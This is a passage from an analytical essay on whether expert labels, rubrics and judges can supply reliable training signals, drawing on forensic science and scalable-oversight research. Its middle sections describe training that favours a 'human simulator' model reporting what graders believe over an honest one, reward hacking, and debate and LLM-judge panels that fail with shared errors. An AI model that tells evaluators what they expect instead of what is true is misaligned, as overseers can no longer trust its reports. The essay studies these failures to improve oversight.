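A rubric can extend a small amount of expert judgment to a whole training run. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the investment company Vanguard, describes a method for improving search queries in which experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric, compare its scores with the experts' grades, and then have a fixed model apply it throughout training. The comparison would catch a rubric that misrepresented the experts' judgment, but not one that reproduced their mistakes.

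Their method has another safeguard, because the rubric supplies only part of the reward. The rest depends on whether the search finds passages that contain a known answer:

reward = a × (search result) + (1 − a) × (rubric score)

In the sleeve example, suppose the developer knows that the friend did cough, and replaces the search result with a signal that is 1 for the doubtful answer and 0 for the other. The doubtful answer then earns the higher reward only if a is above about 0.4, because below that the rubric still outweighs this signal.

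Models trained on rubrics do learn to satisfy them. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model in several ways and scored the results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written scoring rubrics that OpenAI released in 2025. A model that imitated expert answers scored 20.4%, one trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with rubrics that another model had written from reference answers scored 35.9%. When a model writes rubrics this way, a mistake in a reference answer could become a scoring criterion that no expert wrote.

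HealthBench is a rubric test, so a higher score doesn't show that patients would be better off. Gunjal and colleagues also tested models on multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers. The best rubric method beat training on a judge's overall ratings by up to 7% on those questions and up to 31% on HealthBench. The two results come from different training sets, so the difference doesn't measure how much the models were merely pleasing physicians, but rubric training evidently also improved performance on a test that isn't scored by rubric. Wrong criteria are hardest to notice on tasks with no verifiable answer, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to those tasks.

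### How far physicians agree

HealthBench has unusually good data on how consistently professionals apply such criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

Most cases had two graders, and the graders marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people who did that at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. Treating every case as a pair gives

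κ ≈ (77.5 − 64.6) / (100 − 64.6) ≈ 0.36

Practitioners of traditional Korean medicine did better than this, at 0.69, when they judged whether a tongue had a yellow coating. That question is easier, and the higher figure doesn't mean tongue diagnosis is more valid than medicine.

Individual physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. Missing context more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing more complete cases. But if all 186 physicians had shared a false belief, it would not have made them disagree.

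Models apply these criteria about as consistently as physicians do. The usual measure is macro F1, which averages a grader's scores for identifying "met" and "not met". OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample, got 0.707, and then used the same grader to assess 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria. In *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored 0.672 against one another, and the model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against them.

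Two graders can agree with physicians about equally often and still give the same model different scores. When the MeditronFO team used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that several physicians had agreed on. A developer who changed graders could easily mistake this kind of shift for a change in medical quality.

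For a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubrics for each example over three phases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. Several rounds of review should remove careless criteria and eccentric opinions, but not a mistaken belief that all the reviewers share. A doctor or model that correctly rejected such a belief would lose points. Medicine has some protection against shared mistakes because clinical trials have tested many of its treatments. Bloodstain analysts could write rubrics in the same three phases, but they would have much less evidence to draw on.

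### What a model may already know

The pretraining text probably also includes the reports by the National Academies, PCAST and NIST, along with articles about wrongful convictions. A model may therefore contain enough information to give a better answer than the analyst who grades it would.

No one seems to have published tests of current language models' answers about bite marks, hair comparison or bloodstains. In the closest studies, professionals judged a model's answers. Baptista, Silva and colleagues (2025) did this for forensic dentistry in *Experts' opinion following ChatGPT's responses to prompts on Forensic Odontology*. In *Can large language models serve as consultants*, two forensic experts assessed models' reasoning about causes of death and found that the models used the field's terminology accurately. Such graders could mark down an answer that rejected a method outright, however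 good the answer was. In an older evaluation, Guleria, Krishan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT*, found many incomplete or inaccurate forensic answers and some invented references, but models have changed too much since then for these findings to describe current ones.

A model may also not have absorbed the critical literature, even though it is public. The University of Turku's *AI models show promise in evaluating complex forensic evidence in legal contexts* describes a study in which models assessed testimony from firearms examiners. The researchers confirmed that standard models lacked the detailed forensic knowledge supplied to an enhanced version.

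### Drawing out an answer the grader would reject

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the problem with two hypothetical models. A "direct translator" does this, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on a model's behavior can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. They give the example of a model that answers questions about the weather from measurements such as temperature and rainfall. Its developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly check its answers about sunshine. On every question where the evaluators are right, an honest model and a model that predicts the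 evaluators' verdict give the same answer and get the same reward. Training therefore can't distinguish the two models, which may give different answers later.

When the grader is mistaken, the two models earn different rewards in training. On the sleeve question, the model that predicts the analyst's verdict earns 1.00 and the honest one earns 0.34, so training favors the simulator. The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It shows only that methods that depend on behavior alone cannot make certain that a model is honest. Training might still usually produce an honest model, and researchers can also examine a model's internal activity.

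One way around a bad grader is to do without one. Wen and colleagues developed Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds mutually predictable and that don't contradict one another. It scores each set as

score = α × (how well each label follows from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. They then trained the model on the labels it had found. On TruthfulQA, a large Llama model did as well as one trained on correct labels, which suggests that the pretrained model could separate many misconceptions from facts even though simple prompting failed to show it. On a task where models had to guess from blog posts which author was male, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people.

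The method failed when Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with quality, and it did no better than guessing. Bloodstains pose nearly the opposite problem, because the wrong rule is easy to connect with the question. If every fine spray is labeled "blow or gunshot", the model can predict each label from the others, and no label contradicts another. The method could produce labels that match the manuals or labels that match their critics, depending on which set is more coherent as measured by the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that several such methods, including debate between models, optimize this same measure of coherence. If so, agreement among these methods is weak evidence that an answer is true.

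Canavan and colleagues tested these methods on data in which a feature other than truth stood out. In one set of math problems, the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. In another test, the statements' political leaning was more conspicuous to the model than their accuracy. Most methods found the most conspicuous feature instead of the one the prompt specified. No method was reliable, and combining several helped only partly. In text about bloodstains, what an analyst would say is likely to be a conspicuous feature.

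*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes another approach, in which a model is trained on answers labeled with the level of oversight each received, then asked for an answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. A developer might use answers approved by trainees, by senior analysts and by researchers who had made the stains themselves. Without the answers approved by researchers, the model might infer that better evaluators apply the rule more firmly, since that could be the main difference between trainees and senior analysts.

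### Debate before a mistaken judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. On the sleeve question, the model arguing that the stain came from a cough could cite the analysts who mistook coughed blood for an impact pattern. A judge who had learned only from manuals might never have heard of them.

AI debate has helped people correct mistaken beliefs, though less often when they were confident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Their accuracy in judging whether claims were true rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side. After debates, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held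 with low confidence, 50.0% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with strong confidence. An examiner with 20 years' experience is probably closest to the strongly confident judges. The debaters could also cite scientific sources, which may not exist for an untested rule.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), about half the human judges began with a false belief about an unfamiliar technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Group voting that gave more weight to confident votes raised it to 65.3%. These judges had no professional attachment to the beliefs, so the results may overstate how much these methods would help examiners.

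The results were less consistent when models acted as judges. Carro and colleagues put a false belief in some judges' instructions, much like giving a grader a faulty rubric. After debate, these judges' accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More judges helped only if they differed. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that disagreed with the other two dropped a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, judges in the minority dropped a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) found that its best three-model jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than its best single judge, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes.

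The format of a debate can also exclude the right answer. If one model argues that a blow caused the stains and the other argues that a cough did, a judge who must choose between them can't say that the stains fit both causes. The verdict form in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) would suit this case better because it lets the judge mark both debaters as incorrect. Persuasion would still be a problem, though. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can change how people interpret it.

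Every debate also has to stop at something the judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training in mathematics made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward. The judge's instructions allow solutions to use well-known facts from an undergraduate degree without proof, which is reasonable because mathematicians have proved those facts. In a debate about bloodstains, the well-known facts would come from the manuals and would include the disputed rule.

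*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For the sleeve, the models might reduce the disagreement to whether a cough can produce drops as small as those from a blow. An analyst who believes the rule will say no, and further argument may not change that answer, but a researcher could test it by coughing blood onto cloth and measuring the drops.

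## How to find out whether labels track the truth

Suppose a police laboratory offers a developer 10,000 photographs of bloodstains, each with an analyst's label of "impact" or "not impact". The developer can start by checking the paperwork, and make new bloodstains, the most expensive check, only if the cheaper checks suggest that it is worth the money. Each check misses some kinds of mistake, so passing one is not enough.

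### The labels' history

The developer first needs to find out who labeled the photographs, what rule they followed, what else they knew about each case, and whether anything could have shown a label to be wrong. This takes a few days of reading and some interviews.

If two analysts supplied 7,000 of the labels, the collection mostly records two people's habits. If the laboratory's manual defines an impact pattern by the size of the drops, the labels mostly record drop size, which a program could measure without learning from anyone's opinion. The forms detectives sent with the evidence show what the analysts read before looking at the stains. According to *Biased and Biasing*, over 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

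The developer should also ask how many labels the laboratory has corrected because of later evidence, such as a video or a hospital record showing that the victim was coughing blood. If it has corrected none in twenty years, the most likely explanation is that nobody could have noticed a mistake.

This check can give reasons to reject labels, but it can't show that they are right, because an analyst can document every step and still be wrong. Missing documentation doesn't show that a label is wrong, either.

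### Labeling the same cases again

Next, the developer removes the labels from a sample of photographs and has analysts label them again. Some photographs go back to the analyst who first labeled them, mixed in with new ones, after enough time for that analyst to forget them. Others go to a second analyst who doesn't know the first one's answer. Both analysts should be free to say that they can't tell, because analysts also disagree about which photographs can be judged. In the palm print study that Khan and Carriquiry reanalyzed, other examiners found usable about a third of the prints that one examiner had rejected as having no value.

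Suppose two analysts label the same 200 photographs. Both say "impact" for 90 of them and "not impact" for 70. The first analyst alone says "impact" for 25, and the second alone for 15. They agree on 160 photographs, or 80%. Since the first says "impact" 57.5% of the time and the second 52.5%, they would agree by chance on 0.575 × 0.525 + 0.425 × 0.475, or about 50.4%. Kappa is therefore

κ = (80 − 50.4) / (100 − 50.4) ≈ 0.60

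Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each analyst said "impact" for only 12 of the 200 photographs and they agreed on 184, their agreement would rise to 92%. But they would agree on about 89% by chance, so kappa would fall to 0.29. The developer should therefore look at the counts as well as kappa.

A low kappa is a bad sign, but a high one is only weak evidence that labels are correct, because analysts can share mistakes. The two invented professions have the same error rate, about 11%. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, two examiners from the hard-case profession agree on 83% of cases, for a kappa of 0.66, while two from the taught-rule profession agree on 94%, for a kappa of 0.88. A developer who bought the labels with the higher kappa would get those of the taught-rule profession, whose errors can't be removed by voting.

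### Changing the story

The third check is an experiment in which the developer gives analysts the same photographs with different stories and sees whether the labels change. For example, the suspect has confessed to a beating in one story and has a verified alibi in the other.

The stories should differ only in facts that have no bearing on the analyst's task. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test for this. Let E be the evidence the analyst examines, H and A the two explanations to choose between, and C a fact about the case. C is irrelevant to the task if

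P(E | H, C) = P(E | H) and P(E | A, C) = P(E | A)

A confession may make a beating more likely, but it doesn't change what kind of stain a beating leaves, so it is irrelevant. The type of cloth is relevant because it changes how the blood spreads. Blood in the victim's airway is also relevant because it makes a fine spray more probable even if nobody hit him.

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror made this kind of experiment well known. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early one, in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The same paper reports similar effects in bloodstain analysis. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* cites research in which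 irrelevant information influenced how dentists matched dental X-rays. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, that showed confirmation bias. This is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in this laboratory.

Assigning the stories at random lets the developer test whether they bias the analysts' labels. Comparing old cases with and without a confession might save money, but people who confess to a beating are more likely to have committed one, so even unbiased analysts would label more of those stains "impact".

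The experiment has to be fairly large. Suppose analysts say "impact" for 60% of photographs with the confession and 48% with the alibi. With 100 independent answers for each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the 12-point gap could be chance. With 400 for each version, the margin is about 7 points. If the same analysts see each photograph twice, some photographs should have the same story both times, to show how often analysts change their answers even when the story doesn't change.

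Even a small shift in an expert's threshold can change what a label means. Thompson fitted a model to a large study of fingerprint examiners, who declare an identification when two prints seem similar enough. At the threshold they used, an identification was about 500 times as likely when the prints came from the same finger as when they didn't. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation cut that ratio to around 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cut the ratio to 39. An examiner who has heard about a confession might lower the threshold without noticing and still record the result as an "identification".

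Some people defend using such information because it can make examiners right more often. Thompson accepts that it might, but points out that it can also make the legal system less accurate, because a jury may count the confession twice, once on its own and again as part of the examiner's opinion. The same objection applies to training labels, which are supposed to record what can be learned from the stain. A label based partly on the confession doesn't do that, even when it is correct.

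This test can't detect a mistake that stays the same when the story changes. An analyst who ignores every confession and always applies the same wrong rule would pass it.

### Cases with known answers

To find out how often the labels are right, the developer needs to test the analysts on stains with known causes. The full version of this test is a black-box study. A smaller version is to mix known cases into the laboratory's ordinary work without telling the analysts which ones they are.

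The number of cases limits what the developer can claim. The upper bound used earlier for small studies, the error rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%, has a simple approximation. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. An analyst who gets 300 cases right in a row can therefore claim an error rate below about 1%, but a mistake on any of them would raise the bound.

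| Errors found | Upper bound with 300 cases | Cases needed to bring the bound down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 470 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 770 |

Planning for exactly 300 cases would be a mistake, because analysts with a true error rate of 0.5%, well under the target, have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without an error.

The cases also have to be of the right kind. To claim that analysts wrongly say "impact" less than 1% of the time, the developer needs 300 stains that were not impacts. If half of the 300 stains were impacts, the developer could only claim a rate below 2% for each kind of mistake.

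Nor can the developer reach 300 by showing the same ten stains to 30 analysts, because a misleading stain may fool many of them at once. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per stain and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same stain. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 answers are worth

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44 independent ones

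The upper bound is then roughly 7%, even with no errors.

Known cases can't reveal mistakes on kinds of stain they don't include, such as stains on fabric. The result will also be too favorable if analysts recognize the test cases and take more care over them.

### Skipped and undecided cases

Analysts can also lower their apparent error rate by declining to answer. The palm print study is a useful example because its authors released enough data to recalculate the result. Of the 328 examiners who enrolled, 226 returned at least one answer. Each of those 226 had 22 pairs in which the two prints came from different people, for a total of 4,972 comparisons. They gave 1,785 definite answers, 12 of them false identifications, and called another 775 comparisons inconclusive. For the remaining 2,412, they called the print unusable or gave no answer.

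| Treatment of the 4,972 comparisons | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Count only the definite answers | 0.7% |
| Also count the inconclusive answers, as correct | 0.5% |
| Count every comparison without a definite answer as correct | 0.2% |
| Count every comparison without a definite answer as wrong | 64% |

The last row is absurd as an estimate, but the 12 observed errors don't rule it out. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how examiners would have done on the comparisons they didn't decide. Khan and Carriquiry calculated much higher rates, 8.4% and 28.4%, using models in which examiners are less likely to answer when they would be wrong. Khan and Carriquiry noticed that all 12 errors came from examiners who had reached a decision on most of their items. This fits their assumption but only weakly supports it, because those examiners also had the most chances to make a mistake.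 Khan and Carriquiry believe that more information about the examiners and the prints would lower their estimates.

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by keeping a record of every case assigned, including those returned blank. It also helps to ask analysts who answer "inconclusive" for a best guess and to score those guesses separately. If the guesses are no better than chance, the analysts were right to abstain, and a model trained to give definite answers on those cases would have nothing reliable to learn from.

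### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Cases with known answers are expensive to collect. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate accuracy without them, for patient records where the true answer may not be available. The method needs several people's labels for the same cases. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the people who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

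The method relies on a strong assumption, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) writes as a product. Given the true answer, the labels of M people are independent:

P(label 1, …, label M | truth) = P(label 1 | truth) × … × P(label M | truth)

This means that, once we know what really caused a stain, one analyst's mistake doesn't help us predict whether another will make the same one.

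A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Take three examiners and two equally common answers, and suppose that each examiner is equally good at recognizing both. Let a be 2 × accuracy − 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If the errors are independent, the kappa between two examiners is the product of their values of a, and therefore

a₁² = κ₁₂ × κ₁₃ / κ₂₃

If all three kappas are 0.36 and the examiners are better than chance, then a is 0.6 and each examiner is right 80% of the time. We can calculate this without knowing any of the correct answers.

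The formula gives the wrong answer if the examiners make the same errors. The table applies it to groups of three examiners from the invented professions, and to the ten bite mark cases in which examiners always agreed and were right half the time.

| Examiners | Agreement between pairs | Inferred accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases equally difficult | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Hard-case profession | 83% | 91% | 89% |
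| Taught-rule profession | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Ten bite mark cases | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Adding an examiner from outside the profession can make the accuracy estimates worse. Suppose two of the three examiners come from the taught-rule profession, and the third trained elsewhere and makes independent mistakes on 5% of cases. The formula estimates that the first two are 97% accurate and the outsider 87%, when the true figures are 89% and 95%. A developer who trusted these estimates would give the least weight to the best examiner.

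Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same difficulty. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that conditional independence often fails when tests work in similar ways, for example by measuring the same substance in the blood, and that ignoring this can bias the estimates. Statisticians have built models that allow for such links, and Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on simulated data in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. But Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that researchers can't always tell whether the tests are linked. The history of the labels may help because it shows which analysts took the same course, though if they all did,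 there is no independent analyst to compare them with.

Using language models as extra judges costs little but doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the items and a simple majority vote on 72.0%, although the method did slightly better than the vote on another dataset. The "right" answer in these tests was the most common one among 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also worth only about two votes on a separate task with fixed answers.

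More capable models may share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share, so the developer still needs cases with known answers.

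### Testing the trained model

Once the developer has cases where the truth is known, it can score the model against both the analysts' labels and the truth, using cases the model was not trained on. Suppose the developer has 400 such stains. The analysts' labels are right for 340, and the model agrees with 380 of the labels. The accuracy bounds described earlier put the model's true accuracy between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of the 60 wrong labels it repeats, which the developer can now count. If the model repeats 52, it is right on 336 stains, or 84%, and has learned most of the analysts' mistakes.

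A second test is to cover the bloodstain, which is the part of the picture that should matter, and leave the carpet, the ruler and the evidence tag visible. If the model still predicts the labels well, it must be using something in the background. For example, it may have learned to link a yellow ruler with beatings because the police unit that photographs most of them uses one. A confident answer on a single covered picture is weaker evidence, because a model may behave oddly on any image unlike those it was trained on. A fairer version of the test is to train a second model only on covered pictures and check whether it does better than chance. Neither version can detect a model that bases its predictions on the stain but has learned the analysts' wrong rule.

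A third test is to let someone who wants the model to fail choose the cases. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for programs whose output prosecutors use as evidence, such as software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. The defense picks a standard for acceptable performance and test sets that resemble the defendant's case. The program passes only if it meets the standard on every set. For a DNA sample with two contributors, one set might contain other two-person mixtures with a similar amount of DNA, and another might contain mixtures processed on the same make of equipment.

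A program's average accuracy can hide total failure on a small share of cases. A program that is perfect on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the other 1% is useless to a defendant whose sample belongs to the 1%. Reading the source code would not reveal this, since a program can implement its method correctly and still have a high error rate. Published validation studies may not reveal it either, because their designers choose the cases. Abebe and colleagues found that the chief executive of the company behind TrueAllele, a DNA program, co-authored seven of the eight validation studies on one list.

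The proposal requires a lot of data. The 3/n rule applies to each test set separately, so showing an error rate below 1% on ten non-overlapping sets takes at least 3,000 known cases. Abebe and colleagues would fail a program if a set is too small to give a confident answer, so missing data counts against the vendor. They also acknowledge that a defense lawyer could choose only cases where the program is known to fail, and that their framework doesn't settle disputes over which cases are relevant. Bite marks present a more basic obstacle, because hardly any known cases exist.

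### An audit of "clean" computers

Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, carried out several of these checks on labels from digital forensics. An investigator can copy everything in a computer's working memory and search the copy, called a memory image, for signs of malicious software. Developers train models to sort infected images from clean ones. In one public dataset, MalVol-25, the labels came from the folder names, "WithVirus" and "NoVirus". In the documentation, the dataset's makers say they inspected the clean images by hand, but they don't record any independent check that those images were free of suspicious activity. Three of the paper's authors had helped to make the dataset, so this is partly a criticism of their own work.

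Researchers compared the labels with the results of a fixed set of rules for detecting warning signs, such as code that one program has injected into another. The rules flagged every image labeled clean, 15 out of 15 in one version of the dataset and 18 out of 18 in another. In the first version, the images labeled clean had slightly more injections on average than the ones labeled infected, 11.7 against 10.9. In one pair, the image infected with WannaCry, a well-known ransomware program, had seven injections, while its supposedly clean partner had nine.

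This doesn't prove that the computers labeled clean were infected. Ordinary security software can trigger the same rules, and copying the memory of a running machine can introduce inconsistencies. Nobody has measured the rules' error rate. Chudasama and colleagues therefore call the labels "unverified" rather than wrong. Like blind relabeling, the comparison shows that two sources disagree but not which one is wrong.

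The researchers also trained a neural network on the images and tested whether it scored the infected image higher than the clean one in each of 14 pairs. It did so for nine pairs, tied on four and got one wrong, even though it had trained on all of them. A much simpler formula based on the rules' output had the same average score. With only 14 pairs, a model that truly ranked 75% of pairs correctly would have about a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance, so the test was too small to provide much evidence about whether such models can work.

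A larger dataset, CIC-MalMem-2022, gave the opposite result. It has 58,596 records, half of them labeled "Benign" with no information about which computer they came from. Earlier researchers had reported 99.97% accuracy on it. Chudasama and colleagues got nearly the same result, and accuracy stayed high when they tested the models on malware families absent from the training data. The models' probabilities were also well calibrated, so a developer who looked only at the models would have thought they were excellent.

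A single number, the average count of shared code libraries that each running program had loaded, predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.997. The full models added only 0.003. The count mainly reflects how busy a computer is and is not an obvious sign of infection, and the benign records came from busier machines. A strong single predictor can be a real sign of infection, but other details also suggest that the models had learned to recognize the computers. Of the benign records, 73% listed exactly 395 system services and another 25% listed exactly 392, while 93% of the malware records listed exactly 389.

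Holding out whole families of malware couldn't expose this, because records from the same clean computers could still appear in both the training and test data. Keeping each computer's records in only one of the two would require knowing which computer each benign record came from. Chudasama and colleagues recommend recording how each clean machine was built, what security software it was running and how its memory was copied. These details are easy to write down when the image is made, but nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

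## Replacing opinions with known causes and outcomes

If analysts' labels turn out to be unreliable, a developer may be able to train on known causes or outcomes instead. The developer can label a bloodstain with what made it, a fingerprint with whose finger left it, and a hair root with whether the laboratory got a DNA profile from it. These labels don't depend on an examiner's judgment, but they have their own faults, and switching to them often changes what the model is trained to predict.

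### Bloodstains made to order

Attinger, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A data set of bloodstain patterns for teaching and research*, describe 61 patterns they made with two machines. In one, a rubber cord swings a wooden rod onto a hockey puck that holds about a milliliter of blood. In the other, a cylinder slides down a guide rod and lands on the blood. They measured the impact speed from high-speed film, caught the drops on sheets of paper or poster board between 30 centimeters and about two meters away, and scanned the sheets. A text file with each image records the conditions. Because they made every pattern by impact, the label "impact" is right for all 61. A developer could also use the recorded conditions to train a model to estimate the speed or distance.

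Only what the machine did is known for certain. Calling the result a beating assumes that a rod hitting a puddle resembles a weapon hitting a person, who has skin and hair. The blood came from pigs and contained an anticoagulant. Most of it landed on smooth poster board in a small closed room with still air, so a model trained on these images could do badly on bloodstains on a shirt. All 61 patterns are from impacts, so anyone training a classifier has to find other kinds of stain elsewhere.

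### A network that lost to a constant answer

In *Explainable deep learning in bloodstain pattern analysis*, Pasalidi Chantzi, Millington and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell impact patterns from other patterns. They used the 61 beating patterns, 32 from a similar collection of gunshot spatter, and 35 non-impact patterns that they made with horse blood. Eighteen of these came from a pump that imitates a bleeding artery, and the other 17 were small drops thrown up when blood dripped into a pool. They trained and tested the network ten times, with 19 test images each time.

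The average accuracy was 67.3%. The abstract reports "up to 79%", which was the best of the ten runs. But 93 of the 128 images were impacts, so a program that always answered "impact" would be right on 72.7% of the collection. Pasalidi Chantzi and colleagues give these counts but don't make the comparison.

Their results for each run also make it possible to work out what the network got wrong. The figures fit a test set of 14 impact and five non-impact images, which gives these totals over the ten runs:

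| Actual cause | Network answered "impact" | Network answered "non-impact" |
|---|---|---|
| Impact (140 tests) | 113 | 27 |
| Non-impact (50 tests) | 35 | 15 |

The network correctly classified only 15 of 50 non-impact patterns (30%). It also mislabeled 19% of the impact patterns as "non-impact", and with so few images, the difference could be due to chance.

Pasalidi Chantzi and colleagues call the work a pilot and list the uneven classes among its limitations. They also say that comparing the model with analysts' error rates would be an overreach. That is right, but it conflicts with their conclusion that the model is arguably a significant improvement on manual classification.

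One likely reason for the poor result is that they shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels. Attinger and colleagues report that software can count more than 36,000 spots on one of their 70 by 110 centimeter sheets. In the shrunken image, that sheet has fewer than two pixels per spot, and each pixel covers roughly three by four millimeters. Shrinking the image left the label correct but removed much of the detail that might have supported it.

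The more general problem is that the cause of each stain coincided exactly with the source of its image. All the impact images came from published collections, while the team photographed its own non-impact patterns with a phone. The beating patterns were scans of pig blood, and Attinger and colleagues had edited stickers, tape and pencil marks out of them. Pasalidi Chantzi and colleagues left out gunshot images with black markings but kept a few non-impact images that showed a ruler. A network could learn to label an image "non-impact" because it shows a ruler or looks like a phone photograph. It would then do very well on test images from the same sources but fail on images from a crime scene.

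This network's score is too low to suggest that it learned such a shortcut. A better network might have learned it and been mistaken for a breakthrough. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a medical precedent in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy.

The team did check for problems by using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. For one impact pattern that the network classified correctly, the map highlighted the area around the stains, perhaps because of flaws in the image. That warning is useful, but a map centered on the stains wouldn't show that the network had learned how impacts look, because the network might be responding to how horse blood looks on a phone camera. A developer can address this by making both kinds of stain with the same blood, surfaces and camera, then testing the model on stains from a laboratory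 that supplied none of the training images.

### Whose finger it was

Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024) were much more careful about shortcuts in *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*. They asked whether prints from different fingers of the same person resemble each other. Examiners match prints of the same finger, so their opinions would have been little help as labels. The researchers instead took their labels from databases that record who supplied each print.

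They trained a network on sets of three prints: a reference print (a), a print from another finger of the same person (p), and a print from someone else (n). The network turns each print into a list of numbers, and d is the distance between two lists. The penalty for each set was

max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2, 0 )

It reaches zero when the stranger's print is farther from the reference than the same person's print is, by at least 0.2.

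All three prints in a set came from the same database, so the network couldn't succeed by recognizing a database's typical background. The two prints from one person came from different recording sessions, which ruled out matching them by how hard the person had pressed that day. Guo and colleagues tested the network on 133 people it had not seen in training, and removed one person from the test after discovering them in two of the databases. They also reduced the prints to black and white ridges and got almost the same results, so brightness and background can't explain much of the similarity.

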